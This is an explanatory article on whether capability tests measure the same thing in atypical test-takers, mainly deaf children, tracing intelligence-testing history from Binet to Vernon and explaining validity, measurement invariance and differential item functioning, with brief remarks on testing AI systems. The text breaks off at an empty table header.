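# Do capability tests measure the same thing in atypical test-takers? From deaf children to AI systems with other input channels

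## What does it mean for a test to measure the same thing in different people?

A capability test is a set of problems that a test-taker works through under fixed conditions, together with a rule for turning the answers into a score. Intelligence tests are the best-known kind, and others include school examinations and the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI systems. The makers of a test usually try it out on one population and use the results to decide what counts as a high or low score. Other people later give the same test to test-takers the makers did not have in mind, including deaf, blind and autistic people, people whose diagnosis depends on a few points, and lately computer programs. Each of them gets a score, but it is harder to tell whether the score means the same thing for all of them. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, has terms for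 this question.

### One wrong answer, two possible causes

An examiner reads aloud, "A boy has twelve marbles. He gives a third of them to his sister and then finds two more. How many does he have now?" A hearing child correctly answers ten. A deaf child of equal arithmetic ability lip-reads the question, mistakes "a third" for "three", and answers eleven, which would be correct if the boy had given away three marbles.

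The record sheet shows one pass and one fail. A hearing child who does not understand fractions might also have said eleven, and nobody could tell the two children apart from the sheet alone. A wrong answer to this item can therefore come from weak arithmetic or from not hearing the question correctly. Hearing children nearly always hear it correctly, so the test makers can treat their wrong answers as evidence about arithmetic. They cannot do the same for a child for whom speech is an unreliable input channel (the sense, language or data format in which an item reaches the test-taker). The response channel, the means by which the test-taker answers, can cause the same problem if a child knows the answer but cannot say it clearly enough for the examiner to understand.

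### What a score is

In psychology, a construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. In the marble problem, the construct is arithmetic ability, and the score is only evidence about it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick treated any single test as one of many possible indicators of its construct.

Thirty-one right answers out of fifty mean little unless we know how other people did. The test's makers therefore give it to a norm sample, a group whose results they use to interpret later scores. On the IQ scale, they set the average of each age group at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. About two people in three then score between 85 and 115, and about one in fifty scores below 70. An IQ of 85 shows a person's rank, with roughly 16 percent of the norm sample scoring lower. Unlike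 85 kilograms, it is not an amount of something. The deaf child's IQ in the example ranks her against children who nearly all heard the questions.

The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) describes reliability as the consistency of a measurement when the examiner repeats it. No one is perfectly consistent, so every score contains some error. Reliable scores can still be inaccurate. If the deaf child misunderstands the spoken problems on Monday and again on Thursday, her two scores will agree, but neither will accurately measure her arithmetic.

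This failure is a problem of validity. The main American reference on testing is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, defines the term as how well theory and evidence back a particular reading of the scores for a proposed use. Validity is thus a property of an interpretation, and the chapter rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. The same score can support one interpretation but not another, and an interpretation that is sound for hearing children can fail for deaf children. Messick thought that how far a score's meaning holds across people, groups and settings would always be an open empirical question.

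Predictive validity is a narrower concept, defined as how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as school marks. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, theorists in the first half of the twentieth century understood validity in general as a statistic for how well test scores predicted some criterion. In the 2014 Standards, successful prediction is one of several kinds of evidence for validity.

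### Messick's two threats

Messick sorted the ways in which a score can mislead under two headings, and the rest of the field still uses them.

Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something the test was not meant to measure. Lip-reading skill in the marble problem is one source. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with such heavy reading demands that poor readers score too low for what they know. Scores can also be too high, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test or spots a clue in the wording of an item.

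Every spoken item requires hearing. This requirement adds almost no variance to scores in a norm sample where everyone hears well, but it does add variance when the test is given to a group in which hearing varies. In its fairness guidance, the Educational Testing Service, the American test publisher where Messick worked, notes that irrelevant content may or may not be unfair, and considers whether it affects all test-takers to about the same extent. Repeating the test does not remove the distortion caused by differences in hearing, because it recurs each time, so Messick counted it as reliable variance.

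Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of what it claims to measure. *Validity* gives the example of an anxiety test that covers only bodily reactions and omits emotions, thoughts and situations.

In Messick's view, both threats are present in every assessment, and reducing one can worsen the other. Suppose an examiner, worried about the marble problem, drops every verbal item for the deaf child and keeps only block patterns and picture puzzles. Misheard speech can no longer lower her score, but that score now leaves out reasoning with words, such as saying what two things have in common. The hearing child's score includes it, yet both are called IQ. Clinicians do drop verbal items in this way. Reesman, Day and colleagues (2014), in *Review of Intellectual Assessment Measures for Children Who Are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, criticised reports that leave out language-based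 reasoning because the available measures would be unfair to the child. They wrote that the ability does not "cease to exist" just because nobody tested it. They also doubted that dropping verbal items always removes the influence of language, since a child may solve a puzzle presented entirely in pantomime by talking it through in her head.

Reesman and colleagues set out arguments for and against using a separate norm sample of deaf children. They thought separate norms might be necessary when a child signs and the test measures reasoning in spoken English. Separate norms might not be necessary for a child who has had a visible language from early on and takes a nonverbal test, and a child who speaks with the help of a cochlear implant may resemble the hearing sample more closely. Deaf children also differ so much in the cause of their deafness and in their language history that it is unclear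 who should be in the sample. Even with separate norms, the marble problem would remain, because new norms change the comparison group but not the causes of a wrong answer. A deaf child who scored 100 on deaf norms for a spoken arithmetic test would be average, among deaf children, at some mixture of arithmetic and lip-reading.

What counts as irrelevant is open to dispute. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but a proper part of what is measured in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a goal. Similarly, if the marble problem were meant to test how well children handle numbers they hear, hearing would be part of the construct. No statistic can decide this, so the makers of a test have to say beforehand what they mean to measure.

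### Four ways of being atypical

A test-taker can differ from the norm sample in several ways, which damage a score by different routes.

- The items or the answers may have to travel by another channel. This is the situation of the deaf child, of a blind person faced with a picture puzzle, and of someone who understands every question but cannot speak or point. The typical damage is construct-irrelevant difficulty.
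- The test-taker's abilities may be uneven. A total score summarises well when a person's abilities lie at roughly the same level. Someone far above average at visual patterns and far below it at vocabulary can end up with a total near 100, and that number describes neither ability.
- The test-taker may sit in the far tail of the distribution. On a bell-shaped curve an IQ under 55 occurs about once in 740 people, so a norm sample of 2,000 would contain some three of them. The makers have very few people against whom to place such a score, and often too few easy items to tell one very low scorer from another.
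- The test-taker may be another kind of system altogether. When a person does well in a written examination, the examiner assumes a good deal that the paper did not cover, because in people these things tend to come together. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, may reach the same answers without the rest. No human norm sample contains anything like it.

These overlap in practice. Reesman and colleagues cite national surveys in which about half of the deaf and hard-of-hearing pupils receiving special education services had additional disabilities, so a child can easily need another channel and also have an uneven profile. Messick applied the principles of validity to scores for groups, objects and institutions as well as persons. The concept therefore extends easily to systems that are not people, but the evidence psychologists have gathered on human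 test-takers may not.

### What a score can support

People use test scores to support at least three different claims, and much of the disagreement about atypical test-takers comes from confusing these claims with one another. Suppose the deaf child gets 85 on the spoken arithmetic test.

A given score doesn't indicate the same arithmetic ability in her as in the children of the norm sample, so her score doesn't show that she is worse at arithmetic than about five-sixths of her age group. Placing her on a common scale with them requires equal scores to indicate equal ability, a condition statisticians formalize as measurement invariance.

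A teacher may take the girl's score to mean that she will struggle in next year's mathematics class. That forecast could well be right even though the score is wrong as a description of her arithmetic. Messick pointed out that the reading load in a knowledge test helps prediction when the outcome demands reading skill as well as knowledge. Likewise, if next year's teacher lectures with no interpreter, the difficulty that lowered the girl's test score will lower her marks too. But if the school provides lessons in sign language, the old score will predict her marks poorly, because the class no longer resembles the test.

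Or someone may conclude that she cannot do fractions. A claim that an ability is absent needs much more support than the other two claims, because it requires ruling out every other explanation of her failure. She may not have been able to perceive or understand the question, she may have been unable to give the answer, or the test may have had no item that measured the ability. Both of Messick's threats can lead to false claims of absence. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes a capable person fail, and construct underrepresentation misleads readers who assume that a person lacks an ability the test didn't measure.

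The 2014 Standards require separate evidence for each of these readings. In an example from *Validity*, a mathematics test works well for placing pupils in courses, but that does not justify using the same scores to decide on promotion or to judge teachers. Good prediction is not enough by itself either. The user of a hiring test should also ask whether its materials suit the full range of applicants.

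### Performance and competence

The claim that someone lacks an ability depends on a distinction between performance, which is what they did on a particular occasion, and competence, which is what they can do when nothing gets in the way. A score records only performance, so competence always has to be inferred, and a right answer is better evidence of competence than a wrong answer is of its absence. If the deaf child correctly answers ten, she can very probably do the sum, unless she made a lucky guess or had seen the problem before. If she answers eleven, we learn rather little, because something other than the arithmetic may have got in her way.

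Correct answers can also mislead, because a pupil may get every item right by a routine that works only for those items. *Validity* therefore recommends studying how test-takers reach their answers when a claim about their reasoning depends on it, for instance by asking them about their strategies or recording response times and eye movements.

A claim of hidden competence is untestable if its defender can excuse any failure by saying that the conditions were wrong. It becomes testable when the defender names the conditions under which the ability should appear. For example, the girl could be given the marble problem in writing, or in sign language if she signs. If she now says ten, the original channel caused her failure. If she fails in every channel that she uses fluently, weak arithmetic becomes the better explanation. Sometimes no such check is available. Reesman and colleagues describe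 a child who has a malformed inner ear, a cochlear implant whose electrodes surgeons could insert only partly, and no other workable means of communication. They ask whether one should assume that this child has no language-based reasoning. A low score would not answer that question, and the report should say that the answer is unknown.

### What the Standards require

For people outside the norm sample, the 2014 Standards mainly assign the burden of proof. Developers must supply evidence for the uses they intend. Users must supply evidence for any interpretation of the scores that the developer's evidence does not support, according to *Validity*. When local data are scarce, evidence from similar tests and settings may count, and how much is enough depends on professional judgement and the stakes. The 1999 edition, as quoted in *A validity-driven approach to the understanding of the personal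 and societal burden*, a paper on back pain, already required developers to delimit clearly the population for which a test is appropriate.

The 2014 edition combined three older chapters into a new one on fairness. An abstract of the edition, *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, calls this the most extensive change to any chapter and describes fairness as a validity issue that needs attention at every stage of developing and using a test. In the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025), Anne Davidson sums up the conditions for a fair test: everyone is tested on the same construct, scores mean the same for everyone, and personal characteristics unrelated to the construct neither help nor hinder. Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2014 edition, described the aim in AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education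 and Psychological Testing*, as access for all examinees "in the intended population". When a test is given to someone outside that population, responsibility falls mostly on the user, who often has no evidence to rely on. Reesman and colleagues found that researchers had not carried out many of the analyses that would reveal bias in the intelligence tests commonly used with deaf children.

A new edition of the *Standards* is in preparation. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the people in charge of it in June 2024. At the 2026 annual meeting, AERA and NCME were still presenting proposed changes to their members and inviting comments. The 2014 edition is the newest in English among AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*, and no successor appears to have come out by October 2026.

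## How did intelligence tests come to be given to people they were not made for?

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction set up a commission on the schooling of children who learned too slowly for the ordinary classroom. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* quotes its decision that no such child should move to a special class until an examination had shown that he could not profit from ordinary lessons. Alfred Binet, a Paris psychologist, and his student Théodore Simon built a test for this purpose. Within fifteen years American psychologists were giving tests derived from it to immigrants, deaf children and army recruits. Many of these psychologists could see that the test did not suit the people taking it, and much of the history below describes attempts to fix it.

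### The Binet-Simon scale

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) set out only to determine a child's intellectual level on the day of the examination. He left aside the causes of any backwardness and declined to predict whether it could be cured. His scale ranked a child against other children and gave the number of years by which the child was ahead or behind. He denied that it measured intelligence as a ruler measures length.

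The scale had thirty tests, arranged roughly from easiest to hardest. Binet thought a child would tire after twenty minutes. In the first test, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In the fourth, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood. In later tests, the child has to point to a cup or a key, repeat three digits, put five small boxes in order of weight and explain how a fly differs from a butterfly. In the thirtieth, the child has to explain the difference between esteem and affection.

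Binet wanted to separate natural intelligence from schooling, so he gave the child nothing to read or write. This removed one source of construct-irrelevant variance, but it left the scale almost entirely dependent on speech. A child who understood no speech could pass the first six tests, but every later test involves a spoken question or instruction. An inventive examiner could mime some of these, but not the twenty-fourth, which gives the child a minute to find rhymes for *obéissance*. The seventh, eighth and ninth tests, on the names of objects, marked the border between "idiocy" and "imbecility", as the two lowest grades were then called. An examiner who followed the scale strictly would therefore have put an intelligent deaf child in the lowest grade.

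That outcome would have contradicted Binet's view of intelligence. He considered judgment its core and the senses unimportant, and he cited as proof Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller, who were deaf and blind but very intelligent. He even provided substitutes for some of the easiest tests so that blind children could take them: a bell in place of the match, and objects to recognise by touch. His descriptions of the thirty tests include nothing comparable for deaf children.

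### Institutions, Ellis Island and Stanford

Henry Goddard directed research at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, then called "feeble-minded". He brought the Binet-Simon scale to the United States in 1908 and tried it on some 400 residents, and later on about 2,000 ordinary schoolchildren. An official inquiry into New York's schools used a figure from the second study that put 2 percent of pupils beyond "any possibility of their ever being made normal", as quoted in *A Study of the School Inquiry Report on Ungraded Classes*. Binet had expressly refused to make this kind of forecast. *Need for Correlation of Binet-Simon Tests With other Tests of Doing*, a 1915 article, questioned whether a scale so dependent on talking measured native ability or only success at school.

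In 1913 Goddard's assistants took the scale to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, and tested newly arrived Jews, Hungarians, Italians and Russians through interpreters. They tested only 22 to 50 people from each group and passed over those who looked obviously normal. About four in five scored as feeble-minded. Goddard found this hard to believe and dropped several of the items that most people had failed, but the test still classified 40 percent or more as feeble-minded. He had no independent measure of the immigrants' abilities, so he could not know which items were at fault.

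Howard Knox and the other physicians who worked at Ellis Island all year instead collected and invented wooden puzzles that they could explain by gesture. Psychologists called such tasks performance tests because the test-taker does something and need not speak. By 1915 examiners had seen enough of both kinds of test to compare them. *Difficulties in the Interpretation of Mental Tests* lists foreign-born people and deaf people among those who do worse on the Binet scale than on performance tests. It also lists a "verbalist" type of person with an intellectual disability, whose fluency made their Binet score too high. How well people spoke could therefore make their scores too low or too high.

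Lewis Terman of Stanford University published the most successful American version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. He popularised the intelligence quotient, which then meant mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. His norm sample was about a thousand Californian schoolchildren, none of them born abroad. He had more ambitious plans for the test than Binet, who thought it premature to assume that mental ability was fixed. Crump recounts in *Intelligence Testing* (2021) that Terman supported eugenics, the movement to control human breeding. Terman predicted that tests would soon bring "tens of thousands of these high-grade defectives" under supervision, and that fewer of them would have children as a result.

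### Pintner and Paterson test deaf children

*Fifty years of Research on the Intelligence of Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children* (Vernon, 1968) reports that Rudolf Pintner and Donald Paterson of Ohio State University were the first to give intelligence tests to deaf children. On the verbal scales they tried in 1915, the children as a group scored in the range of intellectual disability. They came to believe that they had measured language deprivation, the lack of language that resulted when a child could not hear speech. Vernon cites a 1921 work for this conclusion, but Pintner and Paterson were already trying out nonverbal tasks in October 1914.

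One such task was the Seguin form board, a tray with holes of different shapes that the child fills with matching blocks. In *The Form Board Ability of Young Deaf and Hearing Children*, Pintner and Paterson compared deaf seven-year-olds entering the Ohio State School for the Deaf with hearing six-year-olds entering an ordinary school in a working-class area. Each child had three trials. A year later, they retested every child they could find and added the next class of deaf entrants.

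| Group | Children | Average errors, three trials | Average seconds, three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing, aged 6, first test | 14 | 7.5 | 179.7 |
| The same children at 7 | 14 | 3.3 | 112.6 |
| Deaf, aged 7, first test (1914) | 18 | 5.7 | 173.3 |
| The same children at 8 | 18 | 3.0 | 96.4 |
| Deaf, aged 7, first test (1915) | 17 | 3.6 | 134.8 |

The deaf seven-year-olds of 1914 did about as well as hearing six-year-olds, so Pintner and Paterson concluded that deaf entrants were about a year behind. The figures are weak evidence for this, because the two deaf classes differed by 38 seconds, while the deaf and hearing children of 1914 differed by only six seconds. The proper comparison would be with hearing seven-year-olds taking the test for the first time, but there were none.

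The instructions also differed. The experimenter told the hearing children to put the blocks in place "as quickly as you can", but showed the deaf children the empty board and motioned that a block belonged in each hole. Pintner and Paterson thought misunderstanding was negligible, and the children probably understood what to do, but they may not have known they were being timed. If so, the times understate how fast the deaf children could work.

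### A scale without words

Pintner and Paterson assembled a full scale of this kind in 1917, for deaf people, people with speech defects and foreigners who knew little English. The psychologist F. Kuhlmann described its fifteen tests in a review of *A Scale of Performance Tests* that year. In the first, the child replaced seven pieces cut out of a picture of a mare and foal. Seven form boards of increasing difficulty followed. The child then put together a wooden figure, a face in profile and a picture of a ship, and chose from fifty small squares the ten that completed a set of pictures. In another test, the child wrote numbers under shapes according to a key. The last was Knox's cube test, in which the examiner tapped four cubes in some order and the child had to repeat it. Each test had a five-minute limit, and for most the examiner recorded both time and errors.

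The authors offered several methods for turning the raw results into a score. One method found, for each test, the age whose median score the child had matched, and then averaged these ages. Another assigned each test to the age at which 75 percent of children passed it, as in the Binet scale. A third added up points. The authors preferred percentiles, which give the child's rank among children of the same age. The choice mattered a good deal. One child in their book had a mental age of about ten, eleven or thirteen, depending on the method.

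In *Children Tested by the Point Scale and the Performance Scale*, Pintner and Reamer gave the new performance scale and a largely verbal scale to 178 children from a county home, a poor school district and a university clinic. An intelligence quotient below 70 was supposed to indicate feeble-mindedness. The verbal scale put 26 children below 70, while the performance scale put 32, 25 or 8 there, depending on how the examiner computed mental age. The two scales correlated at between 0.43 and 0.61 (1 would mean that they ranked the children identically), and Pintner and Reamer concluded that the scales did not measure exactly the same abilities. They advised using both where possible, but this did not help examiners assess a child who could take only one.

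The performance scale solved the input-channel problem better than it solved the other problems. Its norms came from middle-class children in ordinary public schools, with roughly thirty to a hundred at each age. Pintner and Paterson did establish school-achievement norms for deaf pupils, at three state schools named in *Measurement of Efficiency of Schools for the Deaf*. Kuhlmann admired the performance scale but complained that too many of its tests set roughly the same task. A child with a good eye for shapes would do well on most of them, and none tested reasoning with words.

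### Army Alpha and Beta

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the army to test its recruits. A committee that included Goddard and Terman designed two group examinations, and about 1.7 million men took one or both. Alpha was a written test for men who could read English, and Beta was for men who could not or who had failed Alpha. Beta was the first attempt to change a test's input channel for large numbers of people.

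In a Beta session the examiner gave a few short spoken orders while a demonstrator solved sample problems on a blackboard in pantomime. The men then worked in printed booklets under time limits. They traced paths through mazes, counted the cubes in drawings of piles, continued rows of Xs and Os, and matched digits to symbols. They also compared pairs of long numbers, drew the missing part of each picture in a series, and marked how a square could be cut into given pieces.

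Beta did not require written English, but it relied on other experience that a recruit might not have. Some men had hardly held a pencil before, and three of the seven tests used written numerals. The pictures included a tennis court without a net and a phonograph without its horn, and a man who had never seen a tennis court or a phonograph could not tell what was missing. In crowded rooms, some men could not see the demonstrator. Camps also set different English requirements for taking Alpha, and many men who failed it never got the Beta session they were due.

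The psychologists nevertheless converted Alpha and Beta scores to a common scale. Immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher, which suggests that familiarity with the country affected the results. Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, concluded instead that recent immigrants were less intelligent, and in 1923 he used the scores to rank nationalities. He withdrew the analysis in 1930, having decided that it made no sense to add up scores from different parts of the tests and that tests in a country's language could not compare people who had unequal chances to learn it.

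### Did deaf children lag by years?

Pintner developed a nonlanguage group test for deaf pupils, and large surveys followed. According to Vernon, Reamer tested 2,500 deaf children in 1921 with six nonlanguage tests and found them about two years behind in mental age. Day, Fusfeld and Pintner reached the same conclusion in 1928 after surveying 4,432 pupils aged twelve and up. But that same year, James Drever and Mary Collins published a comparison of 200 deaf and 200 hearing children on a performance test they had designed. They found the two groups about equal when language played no part.

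The surveys tested far more children, but a larger sample does not correct a distortion that affects every child. Vernon, a psychologist in Chicago who worked with deaf people, listed several distortions in his review of about fifty studies. In a group session, the examiner could not check that each deaf child had understood. On the Goodenough test, in which a child draws a man, examiners often had to draw examples to convey the instructions, and children copied ideas from their neighbours. Examiners experienced with deaf children found smaller differences between deaf and hearing children than inexperienced examiners did.

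His table also gives more direct evidence that the choice of test mattered. One group of 406 deaf children had a median of 87.7 on the Goodenough and 98.4 on Pintner's nonlanguage test. Sixty deaf preschoolers averaged 96 on one performance test and 109 on another. Any statement of how many points behind deaf children are should therefore name the test used.

The evidence on examiners is weaker than Vernon suggested. His table marks the studies run by experienced investigators, and none of the five that used the Goodenough test is marked. Inexperienced examiners may have found lower scores because they handled the children badly or because they chose a bad test. The table does not distinguish between these explanations, but either one undermines the early surveys.

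Sampling was also a problem, because nearly all the studies drew on schools for deaf pupils. In the early 1900s these schools also took in hearing children with intellectual disabilities, who would have lowered the averages. The samples missed deaf children who were in ordinary schools, at home or in hospitals for the "retarded".

Vernon's last explanation was that some causes of deafness, such as meningitis, premature birth and rubella in pregnancy, can also damage the brain. In his studies, deaf children born prematurely averaged 89 on performance scales and those deaf after maternal rubella averaged 95, while those with hereditary deafness averaged 114. A low score in the first two groups could therefore reflect a real impairment with the same cause as the deafness. Under this explanation, unlike the others, the test may be working correctly and the mistake is to blame deafness for the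 result.

Vernon concluded that deaf children without additional disabilities score about as well as hearing children on performance tests. Most of the better studies support him. In his introduction to a 2005 reprint of Vernon's review, Robert Pollard credited the review with ending the long-held belief that deaf people were inferior, and with changing clinical practice.

Vernon also suggested, in closing, that language development might be unrelated to cognitive functioning, because deaf children did well on performance tests despite being deprived of language. But psychologists had picked these tests because they needed little language, so good scores don't show whether language matters for the reasoning the tests leave out. Nor were all the children deprived of language, since some deaf children grow up signing with deaf parents. He further inferred that cultural deprivation might matter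 less to intelligence than his contemporaries thought. But a deaf child cut off from speech and a hearing child raised in poverty lack different things, and his studies had examined only the first. In both inferences, he assumed that performance tests largely measure innate potential for learning. He based this assumption on the tests' correlation with school achievement, which is evidence of predictive validity but not of innateness.

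### What a wrong classification could cost

In 1924 the Virginia institution that held Carrie Buck, a young woman from a poor family, recorded a mental age of nine for her on the Stanford-Binet. The state wanted to sterilise her on the grounds that she and her mother were both feeble-minded. The Supreme Court allowed it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, and surgeons sterilised her that autumn. Her school had regularly promoted her to the next grade until her foster family took her out, and people who met her later in life thought she had ordinary intelligence.

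Deaf people could be institutionalized simply because nobody had a usable way to examine them. Junius Wilson, a deaf Black teenager in North Carolina, was accused of attempted rape in 1925. He used signs he had learned at a segregated school, and hardly anyone outside the school understood them. A court found him insane and sent him to a state hospital, where surgeons castrated him. The state dropped the charge around 1970, but he remained on the hospital's grounds until he died in 2001. In 1945, police in Jacksonville, Illinois, found a deaf teenager who could not tell them who he was. A judge declared him feeble-minded, the institution listed him as John Doe No. 24, and he died in care in 1993. Nobody ever reliably established whether he had an intellectual disability. We can't tell from these two cases how many others there were, and Vernon said only that some deaf children may have ended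 up in such places.

### Larry P. v. Riles

In 1971 the families of several Black children in San Francisco sued Wilson Riles, California's superintendent of schools. The children had been placed in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", partly because they had scored below 75 on IQ tests. Black psychologists retested them, taking time to put them at ease, rewording some items and accepting sensible answers that were not on the scoring key. Every child scored above 75. The retest departed from the standard procedure in several ways at once, so it does not identify the cause of the low scores, but it gave the court a reason to doubt that they showed a lack of ability.

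Judge Robert Peckham ruled for the families in 1979. Black pupils made up about a tenth of California's schoolchildren but about a quarter of those in the special classes. The state's defence relied partly on the correlation between IQ and school achievement, which Peckham found insufficient. Because the classes taught little and few children ever left them, he required the state to show that the tests were valid for choosing which Black children belonged there. It had no such evidence, so he barred the use of IQ tests for these placements without the court's approval. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1984 under federal civil rights and disability law, but rejected his finding of intentional discrimination under the Constitution.

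After *Larry P.*, a government might have to prove in court that a test was valid for a particular group, but the ruling did not settle how to prove it. In 1980 Judge John Grady heard a similar case in Chicago, *PASE v. Hannon*. He read the same tests question by question, decided that nine questions might be unfair to Black children, and let the schools keep using the tests.

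## How can one tell whether a test works the same way in two groups?

Judge Grady read the questions to decide whether a test was fair to a group, but psychometricians use statistics. They have to compare people of equal ability, because a gap between two groups' average scores may reflect a real difference in ability, and a biased test can make the averages equal even when the groups differ. Ability can't be observed directly, so the usual methods estimate it from how people's results on different parts of the test are related. This works well when only some parts of the test are unfair, but it fails when all of them are unfair to the same degree.

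### The factor model

Suppose an intelligence test has several subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and block patterns. The factor model treats a person's score on each subtest as a sum of three parts:

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢF + eᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on subtest i, and F is the ability that the subtests share, which statisticians call the common factor. They usually set its average at 0 and its standard deviation at 1 in a reference group. The intercept aᵢ is then the score we expect from someone of average ability. The loading lᵢ is how many points the expected score rises for each standard deviation of ability. The residual eᵢ covers everything else that affected the score, such as luck and any skill that only this subtest requires.

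A statistician can estimate the loadings from the correlations between subtests without knowing any child's F, since in this model two subtests correlate only because both depend on F. Two subtests that each have a loading of 0.8, in standard deviation units, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

A group can differ from the norm sample in any part of the equation. On spoken arithmetic, deaf children might have a lower intercept because having to lip-read lowers each child's score by a few points. They might have a lower loading if those who mishear the questions cannot use the arithmetic they know. If some of them lip-read much better than others, their residuals will vary more.

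### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from a presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, took it over from earlier work by Mellenbergh. With P for probability and G for the group a person belongs to, it requires that

P(X | F, G) = P(X | F)

A test works the same way in two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of getting each possible score, whichever group they belong to. If we already know a child's arithmetic ability, learning that she is deaf should not change our prediction of her score. The groups may still differ greatly in ability. The definition is general enough that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply it to people and language models in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*.

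Whether a test is invariant depends on how people are divided into groups. Meredith pointed out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not when each sex is also divided by age. Similarly, a test might be invariant between deaf and hearing children but still work differently for deaf children who sign than for those who speak.

### Four levels of equality

Researchers fit the factor model to both groups at once, require more and more of its parameters to be equal across the groups, and see at what point the model no longer fits the data. They rarely check the whole distribution of scores.

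The weakest requirement is configural invariance, which means that the same subtests are linked to the same abilities in both groups. A test fails if, say, picture puzzles cluster with block patterns among hearing children but with vocabulary among deaf children. A test that passes appears to involve similar abilities in both groups, but researchers can't yet compare any numbers between them.

Metric invariance adds the requirement that loadings be equal, so an extra unit of ability raises scores by the same number of points in both groups. Researchers can then compare how widely the ability varies within each group, or how steeply school marks rise with it. They still cannot compare averages, because one group may have a lower intercept.

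If the intercepts are equal too, the test has scalar invariance, and people of equal ability can expect equal scores. Any gap between the groups' average scores must then reflect a gap in ability, so researchers may compare averages. Sočan (2026) reports in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that most of the field considers this level sufficient in practice.

Meredith wanted strict invariance, which also requires equal residual variances, because he wanted selection to be fair. Suppose people in two groups have the same ability, which would earn them an IQ of 75 on average, and the cut-off is 70. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 5 points in one group and 8 in the other, 16 percent of these people will fall below the cut-off in the first group and about 27 percent in the second. Two equally able people would then have different chances of a diagnosis depending on their group, even though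 their expected scores are the same.

This standard was hard to meet even in Meredith's own data. He analysed twelve cognitive tests from 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old. A model with three abilities explained the results well, but it fitted fully only when he let some intercepts and residual variances differ between the sexes. One of those intercepts was for a test of general information. He thought it differed almost certainly because these men had more education than the women, which the three abilities did not capture.

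Sočan accepts Meredith's concern about individuals but thinks that even strict invariance does not meet it. Scalar and strict invariance begin with a known ability and predict the score, whereas a clinician begins with a score and has to estimate the ability. Any score contains some error, so the best estimate lies a little closer to the average of the person's group than the score itself does. If two groups have different averages, the same score leads to two different estimates. When the test is equally reliable in both groups, the estimates differ by

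κ(1 − ω)

where κ is the gap in average ability, in standard deviations, and ω (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the common factor. With a gap of half a standard deviation and an ω of 0.88, the estimates differ by 0.06 of a standard deviation, or about one IQ point. With an ω of 0.6 they differ by three points. If ω itself differs between the groups, a further discrepancy appears, and it grows as scores become more extreme.

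The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations states in its model for reviewing tests that raw scores mean the same across groups once scalar invariance holds. Sočan's argument implies that this is wrong, though the discrepancy is small for a highly reliable test. Correcting for it would mean giving two people with identical answers different estimates because they belong to different groups, which many people would call unfair.

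### A bias that the data cannot show

A hypothetical test has four subtests, each with an average of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a standardised loading of 0.8. One standard deviation of ability is therefore worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on each subtest. The sum of the four scores has an average of 40 and a variance of 105.12, of which 36 comes from the subtests' own variances (4 × 9) and 69.12 from their covariances (12 × 0.64 × 9). Its standard deviation is the square root of 105.12, about 10.25.

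Now suppose two of the subtests use speech, and their intercepts are 2 points lower for deaf children. A deaf child of average ability can expect scores of 8, 8, 10 and 10, so she loses 4 points in total. That is 0.39 of a standard deviation, or about 6 IQ points.

With data from enough deaf children, a researcher would notice the problem because the model with equal intercepts would fit badly. All four subtests depend equally on the common factor, so lower ability would lower all four averages equally, not just two of them.

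The bad fit still doesn't show which subtests are biased. The children may be of average ability and score 2 points too low on each spoken subtest. But the average scores would be the same if their ability were 0.83 of a standard deviation lower and they scored 2 points too high on the two silent subtests. The first explanation is far more believable, but only because we know something about deafness.

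If all four subtests use speech and all four intercepts are 2 points lower, the child's expected score is 8 on each. She loses 8 points on the sum, or about 12 IQ points. A group whose ability was actually 0.83 of a standard deviation lower would also average 8 on each subtest of a fair test, because 0.83 × 2.4 = 2. The standard deviations and correlations would be the same in both cases, so the test would pass at every level of invariance, however many children were tested. Something close to this may have happened to Pintner and Paterson's deaf pupils on the verbal scales of 1915.

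Separating the two explanations requires evidence from outside the test. As with the marble problem, researchers could switch to writing or sign language and see whether scores rise by the missing 12 points. They could also play the spoken questions to hearing children through heavy noise to see how much mishearing alone can lower scores. Both experiments rest on assumptions that further experiments can check. For instance, a signed problem may be easier or harder than the spoken one, and hearing children have not had years of practice at lip-reading.

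### Differential item functioning

A single test item can also work differently in two groups. It shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for the other among people of equal ability. A gap in the percentage of right answers isn't enough to show this, because a fair item will also produce a gap if the groups differ in ability.

A common way to detect it is the Mantel-Haenszel method. The analyst uses the total test score as a stand-in for ability, sorts everyone into bands of similar total score, and compares the groups only within each band. Here are invented results for the marble problem, as one item in a longer test:

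| Total score | Hearing children, right / wrong | Deaf children, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
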